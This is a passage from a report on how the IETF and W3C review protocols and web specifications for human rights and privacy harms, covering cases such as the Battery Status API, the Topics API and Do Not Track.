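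The researchers first read RFCs and used a text-analysis program to find recurring design concepts in them. At the IETF's Dallas meeting in March 2015 they interviewed more than 30 people, including working group chairs, RFC authors, and current and past members of the IETF's two leading committees. They also took part in working groups, in person and on the mailing lists. From this research they compiled a list of technical properties, defined each in the IETF's existing vocabulary where they could, and matched it to the rights it might affect.

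Connectivity, for example, bears on free expression, political participation and assembly. Confidentiality and integrity (whether data arrives unaltered) bear on the right to security. Decentralisation bears on assembly, presumably because no single party can shut down a decentralised network. Ten Oever and Cath call the mapping initial. They based it on interviews and literature, and did not test whether people using protocols with these properties were freer.

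The HRPC group also had to decide whether engineers should build rights into protocols. David Clark and colleagues had argued against it because rights are not absolute, technology is only one of the tools in disputes over them, and a protocol said to protect rights may not do so. They preferred designs that allow different outcomes in different places, because rigid designs break under political pressure. Ian Brown and colleagues replied that design choices shift power between people, so designers have a moral duty to consider them, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the most legitimate set of values to build in. The HRPC group took neither side. It wrote that hard-coding rights into protocols was complicated and depended on context, and that it was too early to say whether doing so was wise or feasible.

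The group therefore gave engineers questions, under 19 headings, rather than requirements. An author who answered every question, found a serious problem and left the protocol unchanged would still have used RFC 8280 correctly.

### What RFC 9620 changed

Grover and ten Oever updated the questions in September 2024 with RFC 9620, which has 21 headings and is 29 pages long, compared with 81 for its predecessor. They merged anonymity with pseudonymity and added headings for intermediaries (equipment between the two ends of a connection), remedy and miscellaneous consequences.

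Remedy is the most interesting addition because it brings rights into conflict. Someone harmed by an anonymous user may have a right to justice, and a protocol that labelled every message with its sender's identity would help them get it. Grover and ten Oever conclude that such labelling is most likely inconsistent with human rights, since it would expose every sender to identify the few who cause harm. Elsewhere they decline to recommend specific practices.

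The guidelines also added a chapter on how to review someone else's protocol. Reviewers can work through the questions, read a draft closely and speculate about its effects, interview experts or people the protocol affects, or examine running software. Each method has limits. People can describe what happened to them online but can seldom trace it to one protocol, and a protocol that isn't in use yet has no users to interview.

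Before publication, the IETF's steering group (IESG) checked the draft for conflicts with the IETF's own work. The IESG's *Results of IETF-conflict review for draft-irtf-hrpc-guidelines-21* (2024) records that it had no problem with publication, but this does not mean it endorsed the draft.

### The questions applied to one feature

When a browser opens a secure connection, it uses a protocol called TLS to encrypt the page. But a single server may host thousands of sites, so the browser first has to send the name of the one the user wants. In the original design, the browser sends this name, called the Server Name Indication, as readable text before encryption starts, so every network along the route can see it.

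| Heading in RFC 9620 | Question, shortened | Answer for the readable site name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content signals | Does the protocol contain readable elements that allow different treatment of different traffic? | Yes. A network can slow down one site and leave the others alone. |
| Intermediaries | Does the protocol allow for functions at points between the two ends? | In practice, yes. Only the server needs the name, but filtering equipment on the way can act on it. |
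| Confidentiality | What does the protocol reveal, and to whom? | The name of the site, to every network on the route. The page itself stays secret. |
| Censorship resistance | Does the protocol expose identifiers that allow selective blocking? | Yes. Grover and ten Oever use this very field as an example. |
| Decentralisation | Does the protocol create additional points of central control? | The readable name does not, but hiding it may. |

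The first four answers favour encrypting the name. Encrypted ClientHello, a proposed extension to TLS, would let an observer see only the name of the company that hosts the site. This hides little if the company hosts only a few sites, so people who need protection have a reason to move to the largest hosting companies. Network operators who use site names to block malware or enforce a school's rules would also lose that information and have to control the devices themselves.

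The questionnaire is good at revealing this conflict but can't resolve it. Grover and ten Oever say that IETF protocols vary too much for general advice on balancing rights against other design goals. Engineers who work on TLS, not the group, wrote the encryption extension, and RFC 9620 cites their draft as an existing example of good practice.

### A review of domain name verification

A 2018 review is the clearest test of whether the questions change a protocol. Companies that sell domain names register them through the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP). James Gould, an engineer at Verisign, which runs the .com registry, had drafted an EPP extension for places where the law requires buyers to be verified. A "verification service provider" would check the buyer's data and issue a signed code, and a buyer without a code might be unable to register or change a name. In December 2016,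 ARTICLE 19 criticised companies for helping to carry out new Chinese rules on domain names, and ten Oever raised the draft with the working group in April 2017.

Grover (2018), in *HR Review*, applied the questions from RFC 8280 to the draft's fourth version. His main points were these:

- The provider would receive the buyer's name, address, telephone number and email address, and the draft said it MUST store the data it had checked. Buyers had no say in what it received.
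- The draft's own examples of checks included whether "the domain name is not prohibited", so the provider would be in a position to censor.
- Someone could apply for a banned name using another person's details and get that person into trouble with the police.
- A provider that rejected a buyer had no way to attach a reason, and if it went offline, requests would simply fail.

He asked the working group to weigh these effects before recommending the draft as a standard. He accepted that some came from local law rather than the extension, but suggested that the draft could at least describe them.

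Gould thanked him and disagreed. He wrote that the extension left the method of verifying buyers as a "local matter" and merely gave a common industry practice a standard format. He would consider the feedback "in the context of technical issues with the draft". Thoughtful people could disagree here, because the extension doesn't require a government to ban a name, but its only purpose is to carry the result of a check that may include such a ban.

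In December 2018 Grover offered the group ready-made text for human rights and privacy sections in *Privacy and HR considerations for draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode* (2018). Levine (2018), who had given the presenters useful advice in Honolulu, urged the group to ignore it as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction". Another participant argued that the mechanism gave an abusive authority no new power. Ten Oever conceded that registries could do all this without the IETF, but replied that the IETF "is setting a norm" when it publishes a standard, which makes the behaviour normal.

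One supporter of the new sections thought the registries causing the most concern would go ahead anyway, so the IETF might as well keep the mechanism narrow and attach warnings about its use. This seems the best argument both for working on the draft and for including Grover's text.

The draft did not become a standard. Gould posted another version in January 2019, and the working group had it on its agenda that March. It expired in July 2019, and the IETF's database still listed Gould's *Verification Code Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (2019) as an expired draft in April 2024. If the review stopped it, that would be a larger effect than a new section, but the timing is weak evidence. Drafts expire whenever nobody updates them, and Verisign may have lost interest. The expiry also did not end the checks on buyers, which were already common according to Gould.

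### How many protocols have a human rights section

RFC authors must discuss security but are not required to discuss human rights. *Human Rights Reviews*, where HRPC collects reviews online, describes them as individual contributions whose writers "hope" that a draft's authors will take them into account. Volunteers choose which drafts to review. RFC 9620 thanks five of them by name for conducting reviews, which suggests that the effort is small compared with the thousands of drafts that pass through the IETF.

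HRPC linked to a shared online notepad where it listed drafts and RFCs with a human rights section. The RFC series doesn't track these sections, while security sections don't need tracking because almost every RFC has one. Citations of RFC 8280 would also be a poor measure of its use, because an author can cite it in passing, and a reviewer can apply it in an email that no RFC mentions.

The best available indication of what this work has changed comes from Grover and ten Oever, who had the most reason to report success. Seven years after RFC 8280, they wrote that human rights impact assessments of protocols "are neither standardized nor implemented". They also chose not to tell authors how to write a human rights section, although Grover had drafted one himself in 2018.

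### Status code 451

A web server that can't or won't deliver a page sends a numeric code, such as 404 for "not found". Code 451 means that a legal demand is the reason, and alludes to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning. The programmer Tim Bray wrote the specification, RFC 7725. He first proposed the code in 2012, before the HRPC group existed, so this rights-minded change to a web standard was not the group's achievement.

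The group tested it at an IETF hackathon in Prague in July 2017, where volunteers spent more than 48 hours on three tools: a crawler that looked for legally blocked pages, a browser extension that let users report them, and a plug-in that let WordPress sites block pages by country. The judges named the project "Best New Work". Toker (2017), who presented the results with Olga Khrustaleva, described them as mixed in *Human Rights Protocol Considerations*.

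Many sites used the 451 code wrongly. Blocking by country also made censorship hard to detect from elsewhere, since a crawler in Prague can load a page that a reader in the Middle East can't. In the most troubling cases, two large Western platforms withheld pages about gender, sexual health and democracy from readers in the Middle East. The platforms blocked the pages on their own servers and labelled them 451, although the governments there had not blocked them by technical means. Toker worried that the code might give companies an official-looking way to comply with censors without arguing.

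Toker's account doesn't give the number of pages, so it can't show how common this is. A platform that withholds a page without using 451 tells its readers even less. Still, this is the best harms work in the group's record, because it measured a standard's effects after release. It did little to change the standard's text. RFC 7725 was still the current specification when Grover and ten Oever cited it in 2024, and they presented code 451 as a way for server operators to be more transparent, without mentioning the Prague results.

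### Two concerns that the IETF adopted

The IETF does pay attention to harm. In July 2013 the Internet Architecture Board published RFC 6973, on privacy, which describes the threats and then lists questions for authors. HRPC used it as a model. Ten months later, after Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies, the IETF published RFC 7258, whose title, "Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack", states its argument.

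| Document | Who approved it | What it expects from authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RFC 6973 on privacy (2013) | The Internet Architecture Board | To think through a list of questions; voluntary |
| RFC 7258 on mass surveillance (2014) | The IETF by consensus, as a "Best Current Practice" | To be able to explain how they considered surveillance and to justify their design |
| RFC 8280 and RFC 9620 on human rights (2017, 2024) | The HRPC research group, for the IRTF | To think through a list of questions; voluntary |

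RFC 7258 is only a few pages long and explicitly does not create a new compulsory section, but its effect on products is easier to trace than that of most harms policies. In 2014 the IETF set up a working group to encrypt the lookups that turn site names into network addresses. The group's charter gave pervasive monitoring as the reason and cited RFC 7258. Two years later the group published a standard for sending those lookups over TLS, and phones and browsers now support encrypted lookups.

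Encryption spread partly for reasons other than the policy. Large websites had begun encrypting for their own reasons, browser makers pressed the rest to follow, and a free certificate service removed much of the cost. Many engineers were angry about the Snowden documents and would probably have done some of this work without a policy. But RFC 7258 settled whether surveillance was the IETF's business, so each working group did not have to argue the question again.

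RFC 6973 has a weaker record, according to Grover and ten Oever, who also describe privacy reviews as "neither standardized nor implemented". They presumably mean that the reviews aren't required, since many recent RFCs do discuss privacy. The difference between the two documents suggests that approval by the IETF itself matters more than the quality of the questions.

The kind of harm also matters. Engineers already had a category for attacks and used encryption as a remedy, so they could apply both to surveillance once they treated it as an attack. Gould's extension had no attacker. The registry, the verification provider and the government would all be acting as the protocol expected, and the buyer would still lose the domain name, so the security guidelines are of little use against this kind of harm.

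### The engineers' objections

Opposition continued after the group was chartered. The Internet Architecture Board held a plenary debate on human rights in Chicago in 2017, which Marsan (2017) described as lively. According to Toker, the audience received the group's mission well, but some worried that open-ended ethical debates would sidetrack engineering. Ten Oever followed up with an email, *Guidelines for Human Rights Considerations* (2017), inviting authors to try the questions on their own drafts and report back. The Prague hackathon was probably a more persuasive response, because the community respects working code.

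Others objected that the subject was out of scope. The IETF motto "we are not the protocol police" means that the organisation publishes specifications and companies decide what to do with them. Gould's phrase "local matter" makes the same point more politely. On 1 April 2021 Grover, ten Oever, Cath and Shivan Sahib responded with a joke, RFC 8962, *Establishing the Protocol Police*, which creates such a force and tells the public to send its reports to /dev/null, where Unix computers discard data.

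The motto is true about enforcement, but the IETF can't police its security requirements either, and it writes them anyway because most companies follow most of a standard. Ten Oever's argument about norms applies here. Verisign wanted an IETF standard for a practice that already existed, so it presumably thought a standard would make some difference.

The objection about endless debate is stronger. Security reviewers can often point to a specific attack and a fix for it. Grover's review, by contrast, had nine headings, ranging from patents to the presumption of innocence, and an engineer with little time could reasonably ask which to address first. Privacy reviewers face the same difficulty, though their subject is narrower.

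Cath studied these encounters for several years as an ethnographer, watching and taking part in meetings and interviewing participants. She published the results in a doctoral thesis and later in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023). Her main finding was that the IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Anyone may join a mailing list, but abrasive argument, informal networks and respect for long service discourage newcomers, particularly women and people without an engineering background. This helps explain why a reviewer's sound points may have no effect. Cath also co-wrote RFC 8280, which gave her unusual access and a stake in the outcome. One researcher's fieldwork can't show how many proposals failed for these reasons and how many failed on their merits.

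### The group in 2026

HRPC is still active, but mostly as a place for talks. It had held 33 meetings by spring 2026. The IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc) RG* (2026) lists three invited speakers for the March session in Shenzhen, on interoperability and security, child safety, and online harm, and no reviews of drafts. The July session in Vienna also had three talks, including one by Cath on the power of large cloud companies.

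The group's output has slowed. In May 2026 the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc)* listed two RFCs in the group's history and four expired drafts. The July slides put "active" in quotation marks above two of those drafts, one on freedom of association and the other on intimate partner violence. A year earlier Nick Doty, who looks after the freedom of association draft, acknowledged that it "has indeed been lingering", according to minutes in the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc) RG* (2025). Mallory Knodel is the only remaining chair. The group has had a proposal since November 2023 to rename itself Human Rights and Policy Considerations and write for a wider audience, but the IRTF still listed the new charter as awaiting review in August 2026.

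The guidelines may have more influence outside the IETF. In Vienna the UN human rights office (OHCHR) described draft guidelines under discussion at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards. According to its slides, *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), the draft has a human rights paragraph and 15 screening questions for use at three stages of a standard's development. It draws on RFC 8280, RFC 9620, and practice at W3C and the European telecoms body ETSI, and was still open for comments in July. The ITU's members include national governments that have accepted human rights treaties, so advocates there can appeal to commitments that IETF engineers never made, though these governments also order the blocking and the registration checks.

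## W3C: privacy review of web specifications

A W3C working group that leaves a privacy review unanswered must explain why to W3C staff before its document can advance, whereas an IETF engineer need not respond to a human rights review. Privacy review is part of W3C's horizontal review, in which other groups check every specification for accessibility, security and internationalisation (whether a feature works in all languages and scripts).

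Two groups have done most of the privacy work. The Privacy Interest Group (PING) reviewed specifications until October 2024, when a Privacy Working Group took over. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a small panel mostly elected by W3C's members, looks after the overall design of the web, including privacy.

According to *Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017), no major standards body had a formal process for privacy review before 2013. In 2017 W3C's rules still didn't require a review, although working groups often asked for one.

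### From questionnaire to Candidate Recommendation

Specification writers begin with a self-review questionnaire on security and privacy, which the TAG and the privacy group maintain together. They write down what information the feature gives to websites and why, whether it gives more than the feature needs, whether sites gain access to a device's sensors, and what happens in private browsing. The last question is what else the questionnaire should have asked. Nobody grades the answers, but reviewers can start from them.

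The working group then files a request in the privacy group's public tracker. W3C's *public-privacy@w3.org from April to June 2026 by subject* (2026), an index of the group's mailing list, includes one such request for WebTransport, a way for web pages to exchange data quickly with a server. The reviewers had a month, from 1 April to 1 May. The index also lists requests to review the draft charters of three other groups, so reviewers can comment on a project before anyone writes the specification.

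A reviewer who finds a problem opens an issue in the specification's own repository. Reviewers can label the issue as one they are following or as one that needs resolution. When the working group asks to move to Candidate Recommendation, staff check for unresolved issues with the second label. The working group may refuse a change, but it has to record its reasons, and the reviewer can respond with a formal objection. W3C then assigns a staff member to look for a settlement before a Council rules. An unanswered issue can delay a document for months, but it can't stop one permanently unless the Council sides with the reviewer.

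The TAG has its own tracker, where anyone designing a web feature can request a design review. The TAG's members discuss the request in public and close it with an opinion, but they cannot stop the designers from building the feature anyway.

Timing is the weak point in both kinds of review. In the minutes of W3C's *Privacy Interest Group meeting* (2019), Peter Snyder of the browser company Brave, a co-chair of PING, complained that the group learned of many specifications too late. Engineers from Google's Chrome team replied that Chrome's launch process already included an early request to the TAG. Chris Wilson, also of Google, thought a privacy review should happen when a feature had a "minimum-viable design", usually with a prototype that developers could switch on, but he admitted that nobody flagged that moment. By then a company has already written code, and it can release the feature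 to the public long before W3C considers a Candidate Recommendation.

### The battery that identified its owner

Privacy review came too late for the Battery Status API. (An API is a set of commands that one program offers to another, here the browser to the web page.) It let a page read a device's charge level, whether the device was charging, and how many seconds remained until the battery was full or empty. A web-based word processor could use this to save more often when power ran low. W3C published a Candidate Recommendation in May 2012. Firefox supported the feature from that year and Chrome from 2014. WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, also contained the code, but Apple never switched it on in Safari.

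W3C (2014), the December 2014 version of the specification, described the feature as having "minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting" and gave this as the reason for offering it without the user's permission. Fingerprinting means recognising a device by its combination of traits, such as fonts and screen size, without storing anything on it. The 2012 version contained the same judgement, and neither version included an analysis.

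*The leaking battery* (Olejnik, Acar and colleagues, 2015) compared the specification with what browsers did. Firefox on Linux passed on the operating system's figure for the charge level without rounding it. Two sites that received the same long decimal at the same moment had good evidence that it came from one device, even if the user had cleared the cookies or opened a private window. Other systems gave only two digits, but the paper estimated that combining these with the charging and discharging times still produced millions of possible states. That is enough to link two visits close together in time, particularly for a tracker that also sees the IP address.

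The long decimal also allowed a slower attack. The charge level is the remaining charge divided by the battery's capacity, so only certain capacities can produce a given decimal. A script that took repeated readings could rule out capacities until only the real one remained. Capacity changes slowly, so it could serve as an identifier long after the charge level had changed. The risk was much higher for old batteries, presumably because wear leaves each one with an unusual capacity.

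Firefox began rounding the battery level to two digits. Chrome did the same as a precaution, although it had not exposed the unrounded value. The specification also changed between its earlier version and W3C's *Battery Status API* (2016).

| | December 2014 | March 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | No advice | Browsers "SHOULD not expose high precision readouts" |
| Permission | Not needed, since the risk is minimal | Browsers MAY ask the user, or ask only in private browsing |
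| Openness | No advice | Browsers SHOULD tell the user about the feature's use and let the user withdraw access |
| False values | Browsers can disguise the reading | Browsers MAY disguise the reading |
| Status of the section | Non-normative | Non-normative |

The link between the finding and the edit is unusually clear, because W3C thanked the four researchers by name for their privacy analysis. But the capitalised words in the last row of the table, which look like requirements, are in a non-normative section, and this weakens much of the effect of the other changes in the table. W3C also noted that the document had not changed substantially since 2014. A binding rule on rounding would have had few drawbacks, since Kostiainen, a co-editor of the specification, wrote that none of the important uses he knew of needed high precision. He had a better argument for keeping the permission prompt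 optional, because he said ordinary users don't understand such prompts. W3C's *Battery Status API* (2021) still included the precision advice as non-normative text.

The specification already included a useful normative protection before the finding. A browser that can't report the battery's state, for instance because of a user's preference, MUST pretend that the battery is full and charging. Yandex, a Russian company whose browser is based on Chrome's engine, made this the default and let users opt in to real readings.

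Real misuse appeared soon afterwards. In January 2016, Englehardt and Narayanan scanned the million most popular websites and found two scripts, on 22 sites, that used battery data to fingerprint visitors. In May, Uber disclosed that customers with low batteries were more willing to pay its higher "surge" prices. Uber was describing its app, not a website, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, cited the worry about pricing when it discussed the feature's future. Mozilla also noticed that few websites had a good use for battery data. In October it announced that it would withdraw the feature from web pages, and Firefox 52 did so in March 2017. WebKit's developers also deleted the code. *Battery Status Not Included*, by Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, found no earlier case of browser makers removing a whole API over privacy.

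The three authors also measured what the removal had affected. In November 2016 they examined the home pages of the 50,000 most popular sites and found the feature in use on 841 of them. Most of the scripts came from 33 outside companies:

- 16 used the battery for tracking, 11 of them as part of a fingerprint;
- 8 had harmless uses, such as measuring how well videos played;
- 9 were too obscure to classify.

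Trackers accounted for two-thirds of the scripts that could be classified but just under half of the sites, because YouTube's harmless script was so common. The study counted fraud detection, which some users would welcome, as tracking. Even so, a feature meant to save power was used at least as much for tracking, which its designers had never intended.

Chrome kept the feature, which is the main limit on what the researchers achieved. *Battery Status Not Included* mentions that the specification's authors had suggested limiting it to pages with encrypted connections. By May 2020 they had written that into the text, but in *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2020), a thread among Chrome's developers, the specification's co-editor Mounir Lamouri acknowledged that Chrome still offered the feature on unencrypted pages. Chrome stopped doing so in 2022. *Not Your Average App* (2022) tested Android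 browsers and found that 216 of them, 51%, gave any page the battery's level and charging time without asking the user for permission. All of these browsers could comply with the specification, because it made asking optional.

PING did not find the battery problem but later used it as an example in its guidance on fingerprinting. The review of a feature that reports the brightness of a device's surroundings went better because the reviewers tested the software and read its source code as well as the draft. Chrome and Firefox then fixed a rounding problem in their light readings. Olejnik, who took part in that review, and his co-authors recommend testing the software and reading its source code for every specification, since someone who read only the battery draft could hardly have guessed what Firefox would receive from Linux.

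### Two more ordinary reviews

The Vibration API lets a web page make a phone vibrate. A page can also measure the vibration with the phone's motion sensors, and because no two sensors are quite alike, the measurements help to identify the phone. The 2015 Recommendation had no privacy section. In 2016 the working group circulated new wording and counted silence as agreement. Under this wording, preserved in W3C's comment tracker, a browser SHOULD tell the user when a page uses the feature and provide a way to disable it, for one site or for all. The second edition came out that October with a privacy and security section, which W3C listed among "a few editorial changes". W3C defines an editorial change as one that leaves the requirements as they were, so a browser with no way to disable vibration complied with both editions.

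PING had vibration on its agenda again in July 2024, and by 2025 some browser makers had dropped the feature. In W3C's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025), staff backed a proposal to declare the standard obsolete and advised the working group to start afresh on privacy. A member objected and W3C's Council upheld the objection, so the Vibration API remains a Recommendation, as Le Hégaret of W3C's staff confirmed. The Council expects some members to resist further work on it unless there is a plan for several browser engines to support it.

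The reviewers got further with cameras and microphones. Sites could once list every such device attached to a computer before asking to use any of them. A person with three microphones and two cameras is easier to recognise than one with a plain laptop. At the 2019 meeting, Snyder presented a proposal to reveal only one entry for each kind of device until the user had granted access, and the minutes record "rough consensus that this is good". The normative (binding) text of the specification, Media Capture and Streams, now requires this, so a site without permission learns at most that a camera and a microphone exist, without their names. The privacy group raised the issue, though browser makers had their own reasons to want the change and the working group that owns the specification had to write it.

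Participants at the same meeting also disagreed about fonts. Sites can detect which fonts a person has installed and use the list as an effective fingerprint, so reviewers wanted browsers to stop exposing unusual ones. Brad Lassey of Google feared this would break sites that rely on a company's own typeface and wanted any new wording to be optional. Another participant answered that trackers were already exploiting the gap, so users shouldn't have to wait for a replacement. Jeffrey Yasskin, also of Google, thought the two sides mostly disagreed about timing. He said Chrome usually builds a substitute before it removes a feature, while other browsers are more willing to break sites before a substitute is ready. If he was right, Chrome, the most widely used browser, could take years to adopt even agreed text.

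Counting closed issues in the public trackers would not give a reliable success rate for privacy review. A closed issue can mean that the editors changed a requirement, added a warning or explained the design to the reviewer's satisfaction, or that the reviewer gave up.

### Topics: a review without a hold on the browser

Most online advertisers have relied on third-party cookies, small files that let one company recognise a person on many sites. In August 2019 Google suggested ways to target advertisements with less tracking, including putting people with common interests into large groups. At PING's meeting the next month, John Wilander of Apple objected to having browsers profile people, even if the profile never left the device. In 2020 Google promised to remove third-party cookies from Chrome.

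Google proposed the Topics API in January 2022 after giving up on the groups. Each week Chrome would work out a person's main interests on their device, based on the sites they had visited, and choose matching topics from a list of a few hundred, such as "Fitness" or "Travel". An advertising company present on a page could then ask for up to three topics, one from each of the previous three weeks. It would receive only topics it could have learned from its own presence on the relevant sites. Chrome would substitute a random topic 5% of the time, so that nobody could be sure about any one person, and would delete old topics after a few weeks. Topics reduced what advertisers could learn compared with cookies, which allow a company to compile a full list of the pages somebody has read.

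Google asked the TAG to review Topics, and in January 2023 the TAG advised against going further. Its members objected that the browser would share information drawn from a person's browsing history with any site able to call the feature, without fine-grained control over what it revealed or to whom. They doubted that many users would understand this, and thought Topics would preserve a system of surveillance that the web should leave behind. Mozilla and Apple's WebKit team also opposed Topics.

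The disagreement was partly about whether to compare Topics with the cookies it would replace, as Google did, or with a web without cross-site tracking, as the TAG and the other browser makers did. Firefox and Safari users already had such a web to some extent. Google's comparison would have been stronger if Topics had replaced cookies.

Chrome shipped Topics in July 2023. W3C could not prevent this, because Topics was a proposal that Google had published for discussion, and no working group was developing it into a Recommendation. There was therefore no Candidate Recommendation that an unresolved issue could hold up.

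Google retired Topics, along with most of its other replacements for third-party cookies, in October 2025, citing low adoption and feedback about the technologies' expected value. Six months earlier it had decided to leave third-party cookies in Chrome, so advertisers had little reason to switch to something that gave them less information. The TAG's opinion may have contributed a little to the retirement if it discouraged other browser makers from adopting Topics and so kept the potential audience small, but those companies had their own objections. Google's explanation and the timing both suggest that the decision was commercial.

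### The 2019 dispute over PING's charter

In June 2019 W3C sent its members a new charter for PING that seemed likely to give its privacy reviewers more than advisory power. When the vote closed on 4 August, 24 organisations were in favour and only Google was against, according to a Bloomberg report that ThePrint published as *Google blocks privacy push at the group that sets web standards*. W3C decides by consensus, so a single formal objection was enough to hold up the charter.

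Weiler (2019), PING's staff contact, published Google's objection on 23 September. Google's main concern was that PING was "attempting to insert itself as a required step for all specifications" before it had a formal model of privacy that developers could apply to their own designs. Without one, Google wrote, an "authoritarian review group" would cause chaos in the development of the web. Google also wanted the charter to expire a year earlier, at the end of 2021.

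The objection linked to a working paper about PING's procedures, which was separate from the charter. The charter was milder. As it stood on 24 September, W3C's *DRAFT Privacy Interest Group Charter* allowed PING to suggest changes to W3C's rules, for example to set requirements on identifying and reducing privacy problems. Bloomberg fairly described this as a right to ask for blocking power, but the group would have had to win that power in a separate process. Chris Wilson conceded on Google's behalf that the procedural changes had not been adopted. He said Google did not object to privacy reviews and was increasing its participation in PING. Google wanted the reviewers to keep an up-to-date model of privacy threats, so that designers could see in advance what they would be judged on.

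The request was reasonable, and engineers at the IETF had made a similar complaint about open-ended human rights questions. Google also had an obvious interest in making it, because the company earns its money from targeted advertising and benefits if reviewers must finish a theory before they can hold up a specification.

PING's defenders disagreed with Google for different reasons. Doty (2019), then a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that the draft charter already listed guidance for designers as the first task, and that PING had published advice on fingerprinting and helped update the questionnaire. He added that people from Google had attended the call on which the group discussed the disputed paper and could have raised their concerns there. Glazman (2019), of the company Privowny, thought PING already had the power that Google feared, because W3C could hardly publish a standard over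 a negative review from its own privacy group once the press heard about it. Singer (2019), who managed software standards at Apple, argued that review groups needed no formal powers, because members who took privacy seriously would act on the reviews anyway and "formal powers won't help" with members who didn't.

Singer's argument depends on the members seeing a review and having the final say. Both are true of a W3C Recommendation, but that would not have helped with Topics.

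W3C approved a revised charter for PING on 4 October 2019, as Mercier (2019) announced. The charter runs to the end of 2022, longer than Google wanted. It gave PING no veto, but neither side had much to concede on that point because, as Wilson had noted, a veto would have required a change to W3C's process rules and the agreement of its Advisory Committee. Google got at least some of what it asked for on the threat model, which PING took up, starting from a draft by Yasskin, and had on the agenda in early 2020.

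### The Privacy Working Group

Glazman had one reservation about PING's position. He doubted that an interest group, which can't write standards, should be an authority on standards written by others. W3C's staff eventually came to a similar view. Weiler (2023) told members in *Privacy Update* that accessibility and internationalisation already had working groups to do their reviews, and that a privacy working group could also standardise new protections that volunteers had developed elsewhere at W3C.

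The change took over a year. W3C extended PING's charter three times while members argued about how much freedom the new group should have to add projects without further approval. Le Hégaret (2024) records a formal objection to one planned document, on privacy labels and declarations, from a commenter who thought the idea was not developed enough to judge. The drafters dropped the document, which resolved the objection.

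Jia (2024) announced the Privacy Working Group in October 2024, with a charter to 8 October 2026. The group can publish standards-track specifications, and its projects include Global Privacy Control, a signal browsers send to tell sites not to sell or share a person's data. It has the same review powers as PING and more to do, but slightly less staff time, with a quarter of one person's job compared with 30% in PING's 2019 draft charter. Its three chairs include Snyder and Doty, who was by then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation.

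The group depends on volunteers and seems to have been short of time. W3C's calendar shows that the group cancelled its third-Thursday meetings in January, February, March and June 2026 and held those in April, May and July. Much of a review happens in writing, so the group may still have reviewed specifications in the months without a meeting.

### The Privacy Principles

W3C's Privacy Principles have a broader scope than any review. The TAG set up a task force in about 2021 to write the principles, which describe how sites and browsers should treat people's data. One principle is that sites and browsers should collect and share only what a person's goals require or what fits the person's wishes. The text also supports global opt-outs, which let people refuse a kind of data use everywhere instead of site by site.

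In December 2023, an early objector told W3C that the Principles were about how companies behave, not about technical standards. Later objections concerned money. Lafon (2024), of W3C's staff, summarises one from a member who complained that the Principles treated "billing advertisers" as ancillary to a reader's purpose in visiting a site. The member argued that publishers can't survive without being paid and that advertising based on some user data funds most free content. The task force accepted some of the member's points and merged one proposed edit, but later reversed it. Its members thought sites had other ways to earn money.

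This dispute resembles the one over Topics, since both turned on whether some tracking is acceptable in exchange for a free web, but here W3C had a procedure for settling it. The Council overruled the remaining objections in May 2025, and the Principles became a W3C Statement, a document that the whole organisation endorses. Until then only the TAG had endorsed them, which was one of the objectors' complaints. The Council draws some of its members from the TAG, so some of the people eligible to judge the objections belonged to the body that had commissioned the text.

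A Statement sets no requirements for browsers or websites. It is useful mainly in arguments, where a reviewer who objects to a feature can cite a position that W3C has already adopted, much as IETF engineers cite the policy that mass surveillance is an attack. If Google proposed Topics again, the TAG could quote the Principles in its reply, but Chrome could still ship the feature.

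## W3C: Do Not Track and copy protection in browsers

Chrome could ship Topics partly because no W3C working group controlled it. In two earlier disputes a W3C working group was in charge, and the people worried about harm took part. They still got little of what they wanted, because the remedy would have required other members to give up money or legal rights.

### The Do Not Track signal

When a user ticks the Do Not Track box in a browser, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sends to a website. Mozilla offered the feature first. According to the technology news site LWN, Microsoft added support in March 2011, Apple in April 2011 and Google in November 2012.

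W3C set up the Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011 and gave it less than a year to finish its work. The group lasted more than seven years because its members couldn't agree on what a site must do when it receives a Do Not Track signal.

The group split the work into two documents. The first, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines the signal and how sites can reply to it, but not what they must do to comply. It also requires browsers to leave the setting off until the user makes a choice. This requirement mattered a great deal commercially because most people never change a default. Microsoft had announced in 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user objected, and advertisers replied that they did not have to respect a setting users had not chosen.

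The second document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), sets out the duties of sites:

- The site a person is visiting MAY keep collecting data about the visit and using it, even for advertising, but MUST NOT pass it to outside companies that couldn't collect it themselves.
- An outside company, such as an advertising network, MUST NOT collect data that links a person's activity across sites, unless the person has agreed, the data can no longer identify anyone, or the purpose is on a short list of permitted uses. The list covers capping how often someone sees an advertisement, billing, security and debugging.
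- A company that disregards the signal MUST tell the browser so and give its reasons in its privacy policy.

These requirements are strong compared with those of the W3C reviews described earlier. But W3C can't make a company claim compliance, and under the last rule a company that ignored the signal only had to give the user an explanation.

### Who was in the room, and why they stopped

The compliance document lists contributors from Adobe, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Yahoo and Disney, and two Google employees edited early drafts. Among privacy advocates, Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy & Technology served as an editor and later as a co-chair, and Stanford researchers and John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog also took part. According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), the chairs settled disagreements by choosing the proposal with the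 "least substantiated objections". No company could veto a paragraph under this rule, but a company that lost an argument could decline to use the result.

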